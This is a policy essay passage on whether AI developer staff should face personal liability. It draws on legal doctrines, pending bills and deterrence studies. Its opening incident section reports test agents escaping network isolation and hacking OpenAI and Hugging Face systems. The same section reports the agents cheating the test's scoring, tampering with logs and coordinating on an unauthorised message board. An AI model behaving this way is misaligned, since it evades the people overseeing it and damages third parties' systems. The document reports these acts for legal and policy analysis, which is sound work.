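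If the law made a "safety officer" personally liable for skipped tests, a developer could hire someone with no say over releases to hold the title and take the blame. Compensating that person for a 40% chance of a $10 million fine would cost a few million dollars per release, against a gain of $200 million. Legislators can prevent this by requiring that the named person have the power to stop a release and that anyone who overrules them take over the liability.

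### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the main model involved was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

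Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and around 700 took part in the attack.

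OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

If people had done what the agents did, prosecutors could have charged them with several crimes. But most crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind, and here no human had both. The agents did the hacking, and the law doesn't treat them as persons who can commit crimes. The main federal hacking law covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that it is hard to prove intent against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

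Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but a prosecutor must still identify a person who knew of the danger and ignored it. Just Security contrasts two cases. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, and the jury acquitted the company. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had walked them without muzzles despite repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or were out of control.

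OpenAI's roughly 80 losses of control during testing may look like Knoller's 30 incidents, but different employees may have known about different parts of the problem. One engineer might have seen an escape, another might have known that the safeguards were off, and a third that the network was poorly sealed. Some American courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew to convict a company, but not to convict a person. And crimes of recklessness mostly concern death and injury, which the break-in did not cause.

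Legislators have created several ways to punish individuals without proof that they meant to do wrong. None applied to the break-in, but they help identify who might have been liable if they had.

### Responsible corporate officers

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. It shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew about the defects. In 1975 the Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who was fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse.

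Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the prosecutor must prove that the company broke the law, that the officer's position carried the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that the officer failed to do so. If the officer presents evidence in defense that they were powerless to prevent or correct it, the prosecutor must prove that they weren't.

The doctrine needs an underlying offence. Food and drug law has one, and Congress included responsible officers in the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act. If Congress had also made it a crime for a company's AI agents to break into someone else's computer, a prosecutor could have charged an OpenAI executive who had authority over the tests, whether or not that executive knew about the escapes.

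The executive might claim to have been powerless to prevent the violation. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. But an executive who can't watch every agent can still cut off their internet access or stop the test. Park had also relied on subordinates, and prosecutors answered that he had reason to know the system was failing because inspectors had already written to him about similar conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. If the warning signs at OpenAI had reached the executive, they could have served as the same kind of evidence.

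The doctrine is a poor basis for long prison sentences. Darryl Slabe, a researcher on AI liability, notes in Tech Policy Press that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A $250 fine would not deter anyone at an AI developer. A much larger fine might, but it could fall on an executive who had done nearly everything right.

### Assigned responsibilities

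Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A bank's most senior managers need regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Banks must assign certain duties to a named person.

To sanction a manager for a bank's violation, the regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016. The usual sanctions are fines and bans. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail can be convicted of a separate crime and sentenced to up to seven years in prison.

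At an AI developer, one executive could be responsible for "internal testing of hacking ability". If some rule had required the company to contain its models, a regulator investigating the break-in would have examined what that executive did after the first signs in May, without having to reconstruct who attended which meeting.

The executive could point out that other developers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic's test environments were also open to the internet by accident, and Meta disclosed a comparable incident. British regulators don't have to accept industry custom as reasonable, but that custom would make a case against the executive harder to win. In the example, assigning responsibility helps most with the many-hands problem, because it raises the manager's risk of a sanction from 5% back to 40%. It helps less with vague standards, since someone must still decide which steps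 were reasonable.

### Signed certification

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign its quarterly and annual reports. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement. They also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention and have recently checked that the controls work.

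To convict an officer, the prosecutor must prove that the report fell short of the legal requirements and that the officer knew this when signing it. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer acted wilfully.

A certificate signed before each public release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype was never meant for release. Executives would have to sign at regular intervals, and the certificates would have to cover models used only inside the company. A chief executive who certified in early July that the company knew of no escapes would have committed a crime only if they knew of one. If the warnings had never reached the chief executive, they would have signed a false statement in good faith.

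The certificate about internal controls makes ignorance a weaker excuse. An executive who certifies that they checked whether safety warnings reach senior management, but never checked, has lied about their own conduct. Certification also suits the release manager, because there is a clear answer to whether they had the test results when they signed.

### Direct fines on responsible staff

China's Cybersecurity Law lets regulators fine a company along with the managers directly in charge and other employees directly responsible for a violation. Regulators impose the fines without a criminal trial and don't have to prove that anyone intended harm.

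Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised the maximum personal fine for failing to protect a network to 1 million yuan, about $140,000. This maximum applies when the consequences are especially grave, such as when critical infrastructure loses its main functions. A responsible employee can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for a large data leak. The amendments also added an article on AI that provides for state support for research and closer monitoring of risks but sets no personal penalty of its own.

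A similar law for AI tests could have led to fines on the engineers who configured OpenAI's network as well as the managers above them. This design is the easiest to enforce and the most likely to produce scapegoats, because the employee who typed the wrong setting is easier to identify than the executive who rushed the team. The expected penalty is also small. With a 40% chance of discovery, it is $56,000 even for the maximum fine, or 3% of the release manager's bonus.

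### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would make the company guilty of failing to prevent harm, which avoids the search for a guilty individual. The proposal is based on a British offence that applies when someone acting for a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it. The organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

For AI, the prosecutor would have to prove that a system caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed the system and put it to use, even if only internally. The company could then escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. The burden of proving this would fall on the company because it has the evidence.

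The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a simpler change, treating an AI agent's acts as the company's own, as courts already do with employees' acts. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. Prosecutors would also have to prove a criminal state of mind, perhaps by inferring it from a pattern of harmful acts, which could be difficult and expensive. Under the offence Slabe proposes, they would need to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

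A prosecution in the Hugging Face case would have required OpenAI to defend its safeguards in open court, including its response to the warnings from May onwards. But the prosecutor would first have had to show enough harm. Hugging Face contained the damage and chose to work with OpenAI rather than sue, so a threshold designed for catastrophes would have ruled the case out.

If only the company is liable, staff can speak freely to investigators and the company gains nothing by producing a scapegoat. A court could also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or rebuild its compliance programme under supervision. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the threat of them will change how companies behave.

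But the offence would not cover a release manager who skips a test without causing harm. If harm followed, the company would pay, and the manager might already have left with the bonus. Slabe has supported personal liability elsewhere, leading the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences under which company officers can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death.

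### What the bills and proposals would do

The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest about punishing people. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, its penalties cover "any person or entity" that attempts to violate or circumvent its bans. People could receive "not more than 20 years in prison", which the summary compares to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face dissolution (the "corporate death penalty"). The summary doesn't limit the prison terms to executives, so an engineer who knowingly worked on a banned model could presumably face one too.

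The Hawley–Murphy bill is less clear about who would be liable. Murphy wants to hold accountable "the corporations and executives responsible for those AI agents", according to MeriTalk, but the announced offence applies to "developers", which might mean only companies. The required state of mind is also uncertain. Hawley wrote in an op-ed that companies should be liable when they design agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The announced version also covers developers that only had reason to know what their agents could do, which is closer to negligence. On that wording, OpenAI would have been an obvious target, since it was deliberately testing its models' hacking skills.

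The bill would also cover operators, meaning those who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. That could include a business customer or the employee who started the agent. One large AI provider's contract terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such terms can determine who pays damages but cannot transfer a prison sentence.

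Britain's House of Lords voted in March 2026 to make operating an "unsafe" AI chatbot a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Moves to Criminalize Unsafe AI Chatbots While Confirming Licensing-First Copyright Position*. The amendment did not define "unsafe" and then still needed the House of Commons' agreement.

Other bills focus on companies. The FRONTIER Act would allow civil or criminal penalties when a company disobeys an order to suspend or restrict its AI development (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Criminal penalties could in principle apply to people, but the reported provision refers only to the company. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which passed a Senate committee in April, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots sexually exploit children or encourage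 them to harm themselves (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists tests, published safety plans, outside evaluators and incident reports, but mentions no personal penalties or signed certification. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft reflects the company's published policy proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

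In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed personal liability for executives and directors of companies building highly capable, general and autonomous AI. They would be liable for "gross negligence or willful misconduct", with "criminal penalties for the most egregious cases". He argues that this is needed because lawsuits take years and usually end in fines too small to matter to these companies. If the rule extended below the executive level, its threshold would protect a release manager who made a reasonable mistake, but probably not one who deliberately skipped a compulsory test.

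In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, proposes punishing leaders who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, underfund or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems. Tsetis leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Tsetis, who used to run a food supplement company, says personal liability there meant that problems reached the top early instead of being played down on the way. This is one founder's recollection, and it runs against the worry that liable executives will avoid bad news. Both could be true, since supplement makers work under the food and drug law used to convict Park, where ignorance is no defence.

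Silicon Valley congressman Ro Khanna said that anyone whose AI does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. Taken literally, this would impose strict liability, possibly with prison, even on careful developers.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under existing law, alleging that they ignored safety warnings and deceived the public about ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state wants to hold Altman personally liable (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). The suit is civil, so it cannot send him to prison.

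### Vague definitions, departing staff and relocation

Some proposals are vague, which is a serious problem when the penalty is prison. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models beat most people at mathematics and programming, so a prosecutor could argue that some already qualify. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails here because engineers often learn what a model can do only after training it, while nobody builds a bomb unknowingly. Legislators could reduce the risk by having a regulator list prohibited training runs or capabilities in advance, and by punishing only people who knowingly break those prohibitions.

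Personal liability may also drive talented people away, and how many leave depends largely on how many people the law covers. If a law names ten senior managers at a company of 5,300, everyone else's risk is unchanged, and the company can pay those ten more. If "any person" can face 20 years in prison, every engineer has a reason to leave, including those who work on safety. That is a drawback for a law meant to make developers run their tests, though it may be an advantage for Sanders and Casar, who want the work to stop.

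Opponents also fear that development will move abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and said the country would "lose the race to China", according to the Los Angeles Times. Executives can move more easily than data centres, so personal sanctions might push people out even when their company stays. But they would not fully escape personal liability in China, which also fines responsible staff, although the fines are small. Congress could also apply the duties to any developer that sells its models in the United States, as the EU does in its own market. Companies that still wanted American customers would then have little reason to leave. This would do less about a model used only inside a foreign laboratory, as OpenAI's prototype was used only inside OpenAI.

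## Evidence from industries that punish individuals

Legislators who already fine AI developers need to know whether punishing staff as well would prevent more violations. Studies of other industries often examine a related question instead, such as whether a law's existence or its enforcement changes behaviour. A UK government review of research on cartels found relatively few papers on the effect of making enforcement more severe.

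Violations are also hard to count. The US government publishes detailed statistics on public-order crime but does not try to count corporate crime, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the Texas Law Review. When prosecutions fall, researchers can't easily tell whether companies are behaving better or prosecutors are doing less. Some researchers get around this by studying things companies have to record, such as losses on loans. Others ask managers what they would do, or have volunteers run imaginary companies.

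### Bankers with less to lose

The strongest evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers were personally liable for some of their bank's losses. New England states passed laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. These laws reduced liability only for bankers who married afterwards, so two bankers with similar jobs could have very different amounts to lose.

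*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared these bankers from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers married after a law took effect had more debt relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where a banker's liability had fallen most, which makes it more likely that liability was the cause.

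The laws concerned marriage rather than banking, so legislators probably didn't pass them in response to bankers' behavior. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger. Still, the comparison suggests that personal liability adds to the deterrent effect of the firm's own losses, because all of the banks stood to lose capital when their loans went bad.

Bankers with less at stake were slower to admit losses, which seems to contradict the worry that liable people hide problems. Whether people hide problems may depend on what they are liable for. A banker who shares the bank's losses has a reason to stop a bad loan from getting worse. A release manager who has skipped a test is punished only if someone finds out, and so gains by keeping quiet.

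The study also suggests that lawmakers should consider where people keep their wealth. Suppose the release manager has moved $6 million of the $10 million into a spouse's name, where the state can't reach it. The largest fine the manager can pay is then $4 million. With a 40% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $1.6 million, which is less than the $2 million bonus.

### What British companies feared

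In 2007 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 234 senior competition lawyers and 202 companies for the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's competition regulator. According to slides by Holland (2011), respondents thought penalties on individuals deterred violations most. Criminal penalties ranked first and disqualification of directors second, followed by bad publicity, fines, and private claims for damages.

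Britain made dishonest participation in a cartel a crime in 2002, but the first convictions came only in 2008 and resulted from an American plea bargain (Stephan 2008). Respondents in 2007 therefore gave the highest rank to a penalty that no British court had yet imposed for this offence. A law may frighten people before anyone enforces it, but some respondents may have been thinking of American prosecutors, who had been sending price-fixers to prison for years.

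A second survey for the OFT, London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), gave a less clear ranking. It covered more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones, which rated damage to their reputation and criminal sanctions as the most important reasons to comply, with fines close behind. Specialist lawyers put fines first. In separate interviews published by the UK government, businesses mainly mentioned reputation and fines, though some also mentioned individual sanctions.

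Rankings like these record what people think would deter them, or what they are willing to tell a regulator. The surveys' estimates of deterrence also vary widely. For each cartel case the OFT brought, the 2007 lawyers' answers implied that about five other cartels were deterred, the 2007 companies' answers 16, and the 2011 survey 28. The economist Cento Veljanovski criticised the surveys for counting abandoned agreements that might have been harmless and for relying on respondents who knew little about the law.

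### Adding a personal fine to a company fine

A Dutch survey comes closer to testing what personal sanctions add. Van der Noll and Baarsma (2017), in *Compliance with cartel laws and the determinants of deterrence*, analysed 248 responses to the survey, which went to managing directors and in-house lawyers at companies with at least 100 employees. Respondents were asked to imagine discovering that their company was fixing prices with a competitor. In the scenario, they strongly suspected that the agreement was illegal, but it had raised their unit's turnover by 20%. They rated how likely they would be to end it, from 1 to 10.

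Each person rated six situations with different penalties. The personal fine was zero, €450,000 or €650,000, and the company fine was 2%, 10%, 20% or 30% of annual turnover. Since the company always faced a fine, the answers show what a personal fine adds to the effect of a company fine.

Both kinds of fine made people significantly more likely to end the cartel. The table applies the study's estimates to two imaginary managers who face a small company fine and no personal fine. One has a 12% chance of giving the top score of 10, the study's figure for the weakest penalties at a company with no compliance resources. The other has a 50% chance.

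| Change in penalties | Manager who starts at 12% | Manager who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Add a €450,000 personal fine | 18% | 61% |
| Raise the company fine to 20% or 30% of turnover | 15% | 56% |
| Do both | 22% | 67% |

The personal fine has almost twice the effect of the larger company fine. An earlier report on the same survey, which the UK government review summarises, found that a personal fine raised the probability of compliance by 13 percentage points and a large company fine by half as much. The bottom row of the table is less certain, because the statistical model adds the two effects without testing whether one fine weakens the other.

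The respondents were only imagining these penalties. About 46% of them gave a 10 in every situation, and only 39% changed their answers when the penalties changed. The 248 people represent about 5% of the companies that received the survey, and those who answered may be unusually law-abiding. The survey also didn't state how likely the regulator was to catch them. The only information it gave about detection was whether the regulator had listed their industry in its plan of work, and that made no significant difference. Publicity made no significant difference either, although British companies had ranked reputation near the top.

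Having a compliance officer was associated with about as much extra compliance as a personal fine of €700,000. This may be partly because companies that take the law seriously are more likely to hire one. Another survey of Dutch businesses, by van Stekelenburg, Dijkstra and van Steenbergen, found that personal norms predicted attitudes to future cartels better than any other factor it measured. If most people comply because they think cartels are wrong, sanctions matter mainly for the minority who don't share that view.

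### Personal fines instead of company fines

The OECD's *Cartel deterrence and the labour market for managers* reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers managed companies that sold identical products in markets of four companies. In most versions of the game, they could chat and agree to fix prices. A competition authority audited markets at random and detected every cartel in the markets it audited. In one version, it took the fine out of the manager's salary. In another, it fined the company, which affected the manager only through the part of their pay that depended on revenue.

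In an experiment with volunteers playing for small sums, cartels were active 96% of the time without any law, 63% with personal fines and 59% with company fines. The difference between the two kinds of fine was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against personal sanctions, because no version of the experiment combined the two fines and the volunteers couldn't experience the threat of prison or the end of a career.

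The experiment also tested whether owners undo personal fines through pay, as the release manager's employer could do with a larger bonus. Some volunteers played owners and chose between a contract with a small revenue bonus and one with a large bonus. They chose the small bonus about 40% of the time under both kinds of fine, although in theory they should have offered the large one when managers faced personal fines, to make price-fixing worthwhile again. Real shareholders have lawyers and pay consultants, so they may be better than volunteers at offsetting fines through pay.

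Punishment did not deter managers for long. They were more likely to vote for a new cartel right after the authority had broken one up than later on. The chance of an audit was fixed, so managers learned nothing new from a fine about the risk of another.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has assigned responsibilities to named senior bankers since 2016. The Bank of England, the regulator that runs the scheme, surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of them thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*.

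That figure deserves little weight. Only 120 firms took part, less than 10% of those regulated, as Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*. They were also answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to be positive about its rules. Britain introduced many other banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, and a survey can't separate their effects from those of personal accountability.

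The evaluation also found some unwanted effects, including a lack of diversity in recruitment, possibly because firms prefer candidates with conventional careers when a regulator has to approve them. An AI developer might do the same if its safety lead needed approval, which would be a disadvantage in a field where many of the best people have unusual backgrounds.

The government is now simplifying the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) aims to reduce unnecessary burdens and support growth while keeping the regime's effect on standards. One problem it mentions is how long regulators took to decide on applications. When regulators published the first phase of changes in April 2026, the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) still described the regime as widely credited with making financial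 firms safer. The reform suggests that the paperwork was burdensome, but it is not evidence that personal accountability failed.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The law professor Brandon Garrett found that American prosecutors charged no individuals in 201 of the 303 federal criminal cases (66%) that companies settled through deferred or non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014, according to *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* on CLS Blue Sky Blog. These agreements let a company avoid conviction. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, extends the count to 2018 and reports that prosecutors charged individuals alongside only 134 of 497 agreements (27%). A leniency programme for Swiss banks inflated the number of agreements in the later count.

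Prosecutors may charge no individuals even when the harm is severe. Garrett (2020) gives the example of General Motors, which concealed defects for years, leading to more than a hundred deaths. The company got a deferred prosecution agreement, and none of its employees were charged.

Suppose prosecutors charge and convict the release manager in only 27% of the violations they discover, instead of all of them. If the firm monitors itself, the manager's risk of conviction falls from 40% to about 11%, and the fine needed to outweigh the bonus rises from $5 million to $18.5 million. If the firm doesn't monitor itself, the risk is 2.7% and the fine would have to exceed $74 million. Because the manager has $10 million, a fine could fail to deter them at realistic prosecution rates even with good monitoring, unless they also feared prison or a ruined career enough.

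Prosecutors also lose many of the cases they bring against individuals. Buell (2024) studied these failures and argues that the structure of very large companies makes convicting individuals, especially senior ones, uncertain. Buell thinks policymakers should focus less on calling for prison and more on preventing crimes, above all through better regulation.

Mass prosecutions are possible, however. After the savings and loan crisis, in which many American lenders collapsed, prosecutors charged more than 1,100 managers and executives from failed banks in the 1990s and convicted 839, according to Woll (2021). Many received prison sentences. It probably helped that the banks had already failed, because regulators had taken over their losses and records. An AI developer that skips a safety test may be thriving when the investigation starts, and can pay for a long defence. The convictions also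 don't show that the threat of prosecution deterred crime, since nobody knows how many bankers would have broken the law without it.

There is better evidence that enforcement in general changes behaviour. A 1981 study by Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Gregory Sidak, described in the UK government review, looked at white bread, the product that attracted the most federal price-fixing investigations between 1965 and 1976. Each extra $1 million in the budget of the Justice Department's antitrust division was associated with a fall of about two percentage points in the margin between price and cost. A case in the same region was associated with another two-point fall, which suggests that bakers reacted when the government brought cases against others nearby. But American antitrust law punishes both companies and individuals, so the study can't separate the effect of one threat from the other.

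Estimates of how many violations the authorities catch are rare. In a Dutch survey, 97 advisers, most of them lawyers, recalled 423 plans that were clearly anti-competitive. Companies dropped 60% of these plans, and the authorities detected 13% and missed 27%, so they caught about a third of the plans that went ahead. This is close to the 40% we have assumed for a firm that monitors itself, but price-fixing involves several companies, any of which can confess, while a skipped test involves only one.

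### Reviews of research on corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues, tries to combine the results of 106 studies on pollution, workplace safety, antitrust and fraud. Laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, but there was too little data to say whether they deterred individuals. According to NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, the review also found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions such as fines and arrests.

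In a later analysis, *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies. They found that regulatory policies such as inspections were the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied between types of study. Combinations of measures deterred both individuals and companies more consistently. The researchers recommend regular inspections along with cooperation or education for the industry.

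This could support adding personal sanctions to company fines, which would also be a combination, but the category covers any mix of measures, and inspections may explain why a mix worked. The lack of a clear effect from punishment also doesn't prove that punishment is useless. Most corporate offenders are unlikely to be sanctioned, so these studies may mainly have measured the effect of weak threats.

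The underlying research has serious limits. 3ie, which assesses evaluations of public policy, gives the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence rating of "low". In a commentary, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), the criminologist John Braithwaite praises the review as diligent but accepts that the studies available for most of its tests are limited.

### Applying the evidence to AI developers

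Some findings should carry over to frontier AI. The Bank of England regulates about 1,500 financial institutions, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator could inspect each one often. Staff also move between these companies and talk to each other, so news of a single sanction would spread quickly. However, with so few developers, researchers will never have a large sample to study.

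The New England study suggests that people take more care when they have more of their own wealth at stake, so personal liability may work well on highly paid AI staff. But a fine that worries an ordinary Dutch manager may not worry them. €450,000 is only about 5% of the release manager's wealth, so legislators would probably need to set fines in proportion to wealth or to the bonus.

The cartel studies mostly concern conduct that managers know is illegal, so they are a reasonable guide to skipped tests and false statements, but a poor one to whether a release was careful enough. Even in competition law, almost a third of managers in the Dutch survey were unsure when the regulator would consider an agreement illegal, and 22% thought the law often deterred harmless ones. The Dutch advisers recalled 879 cases in which a company was unsure whether its plan was lawful. In 106 of these (12%),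 they thought the law had stopped an agreement that would have helped competition. Judgements about AI risk are even harder, so the share of useful releases that personal sanctions would delay could easily be higher.

The harms are also very different. A bad loan shows up in a bank's accounts within a few years, so bankers and regulators can learn from it. A developer could skip tests for years without causing a catastrophe, and its managers might conclude that the tests were unnecessary. Researchers would do better to count completed tests and promptly filed incident reports than to wait for disasters, although a high test count wouldn't prove that the tests were good.

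AI safety laws have almost no enforcement record either. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force, and California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI. If Congress created personal penalties, staff would have to guess their chances of being punished. The British survey of 2007 suggests that a new criminal penalty can worry people before the first conviction. We don't know how long that worry lasts without any cases, and the American record of charging individuals gives staff at large companies some reason to worry less.
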